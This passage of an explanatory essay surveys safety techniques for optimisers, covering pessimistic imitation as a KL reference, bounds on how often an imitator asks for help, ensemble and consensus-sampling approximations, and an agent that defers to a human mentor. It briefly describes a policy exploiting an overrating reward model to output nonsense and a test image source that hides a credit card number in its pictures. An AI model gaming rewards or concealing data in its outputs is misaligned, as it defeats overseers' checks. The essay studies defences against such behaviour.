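A policy that stays within 10 nats of the imitator also stays within 10 nats of the demonstrator. As long as the divergence is finite, the policy cannot do anything the demonstrator would never do. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as moving from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do".

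By the inequality, a policy that writes only nonsense has a KL divergence of at least log(1/δ) from the demonstrator, where δ is now how often the demonstrator, rather than a language model, writes nonsense. This minimum could be much larger than it is with a language model as the reference. But if trusted people produce one garbled reply in a million, a reward model that overrates such replies can still give them enough reward to outweigh the KL penalty.

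The inequality depends on the demonstrator being on the shortlist. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the demonstrator stays there forever with probability at least 1 − p if η < p·w, where w is the imitator's prior weight on the true demonstrator. Choosing η therefore requires an estimate of w, and they offer no general method for getting one. The demonstrator must also be one of the models under consideration, which they call infeasible in many settings.

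Asking for help becomes rarer over time. With N possible actions, the cube of the probability of asking, added up over all time steps, has an expected total of at most

N · η⁻³ · (24/w + 12).

Because the total is finite, the probability must fall towards zero, but the limit on the total can be enormous. If describing the demonstrator takes 100 bits, w is about 10⁻³⁰. A 1% risk of failure then requires η to be around 10⁻³², and the limit exceeds 10¹²⁷.

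Results in practice can be much better than this limit. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda simulated a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three demanding clients, each of whom leaves if the choices clearly don't match their tastes. The imitator considered about half a million models of the agent, with η = 10⁻¹⁴. If all the models started with equal weight, the formula would allow a total of about 10⁵⁰. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4% of the clients' requests, and no client left. But the true agent was one of the half-million models, and each decision had only 16 options.

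Long replies are again at a disadvantage, this time because small disagreements between the models accumulate. Suppose the minimums for the models on the shortlist add up to 95% at every token. The chance of finishing a 200-token reply without asking for help is then 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 29,000. If the minimums add up to 99.9%, the chance rises to 82%.

An optimiser regularised towards this imitator must also be able to decline to act. If the models disagree completely, the minimum is zero for every action, so every action has an infinite penalty. Cohen and colleagues suggest letting the policy stop in such cases, preferably with a person available to take over. They could not test any of this, because exact pessimistic imitation is intractable and they knew of no good approximation.

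They also accept that the method limits what an agent can achieve, because it discourages actions that people wouldn't take even when those actions are better. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion makes this objection with the example of a malaria cure, which people could recognise and reward even if they couldn't imagine themselves taking the steps that led to it.

### Using several models instead

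One approximation is to train several reference models and take the lowest of their probabilities for each token. Cohen and colleagues think such an ensemble may be an improvement, but they are reluctant to recommend it where a failure could be catastrophic without a strong argument that its models cover all the relevant explanations of the data.

The silent teacher example shows why coverage matters. Models trained on similar text would all learn that blank lines follow blank lines. If each gives silence a probability of 99% after four silent turns, the ensemble's minimum is also 99%. The ensemble would penalise the first silent turns more heavily if one member thought them less likely, but it would not change the penalty on later ones. The theoretical imitator succeeds because its shortlist includes the real demonstrator, who would presumably speak.

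Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, give a practical method based on a similar idea. It needs k models, of which at least s are assumed to be safe, though nobody has to know which ones. The method draws a response from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities for that response) / (average of all k probabilities).

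If the sampler rejects R responses in a row, it returns nothing. For any definition of unsafe, its chance of returning an unsafe response is at most R times the average chance among the s safest models. With s = 1, the numerator is the minimum over the models.

In a test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would give an unsafe picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling with s = 2 returned no unsafe pictures. It returned no picture at all for 37% of prompts at R = 1, but always returned one at R = 4. The test was deliberately easy, because the unsafe source assigned probability 1 to its own picture and 0 to every other. Also, 30 prompts are too few to rule out an unsafe rate of up to about 12%.

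Kalai and colleagues did not test the method on language models. They warn that the overlap between such models may shrink exponentially with the length of the output, in which case the method would nearly always return nothing. They expect it to work better for yes-or-no decisions and short factual answers. The method also involves no reward, so it doesn't show what would happen if a policy were trained against a pessimistic reference.

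In *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), a later variant of the algorithm returns fewer empty results by saving the responses it rejects. If it runs out of rounds, it flips a coin and either returns nothing or picks one of the saved responses that came closest to acceptance. Those responses failed the original agreement test, so the safety guarantee from Kalai and colleagues doesn't cover them.

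Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, make the agent cautious through its beliefs about reward instead of through the reference model. Their agent believes that rewards could be as low as some large negative number, although the true rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, it has much to lose from an untried scheme, so it avoids such schemes and hands control to a human mentor when its expected reward drops. This method still needs an available mentor, and it does not show how to build a pessimistic reference model for text.
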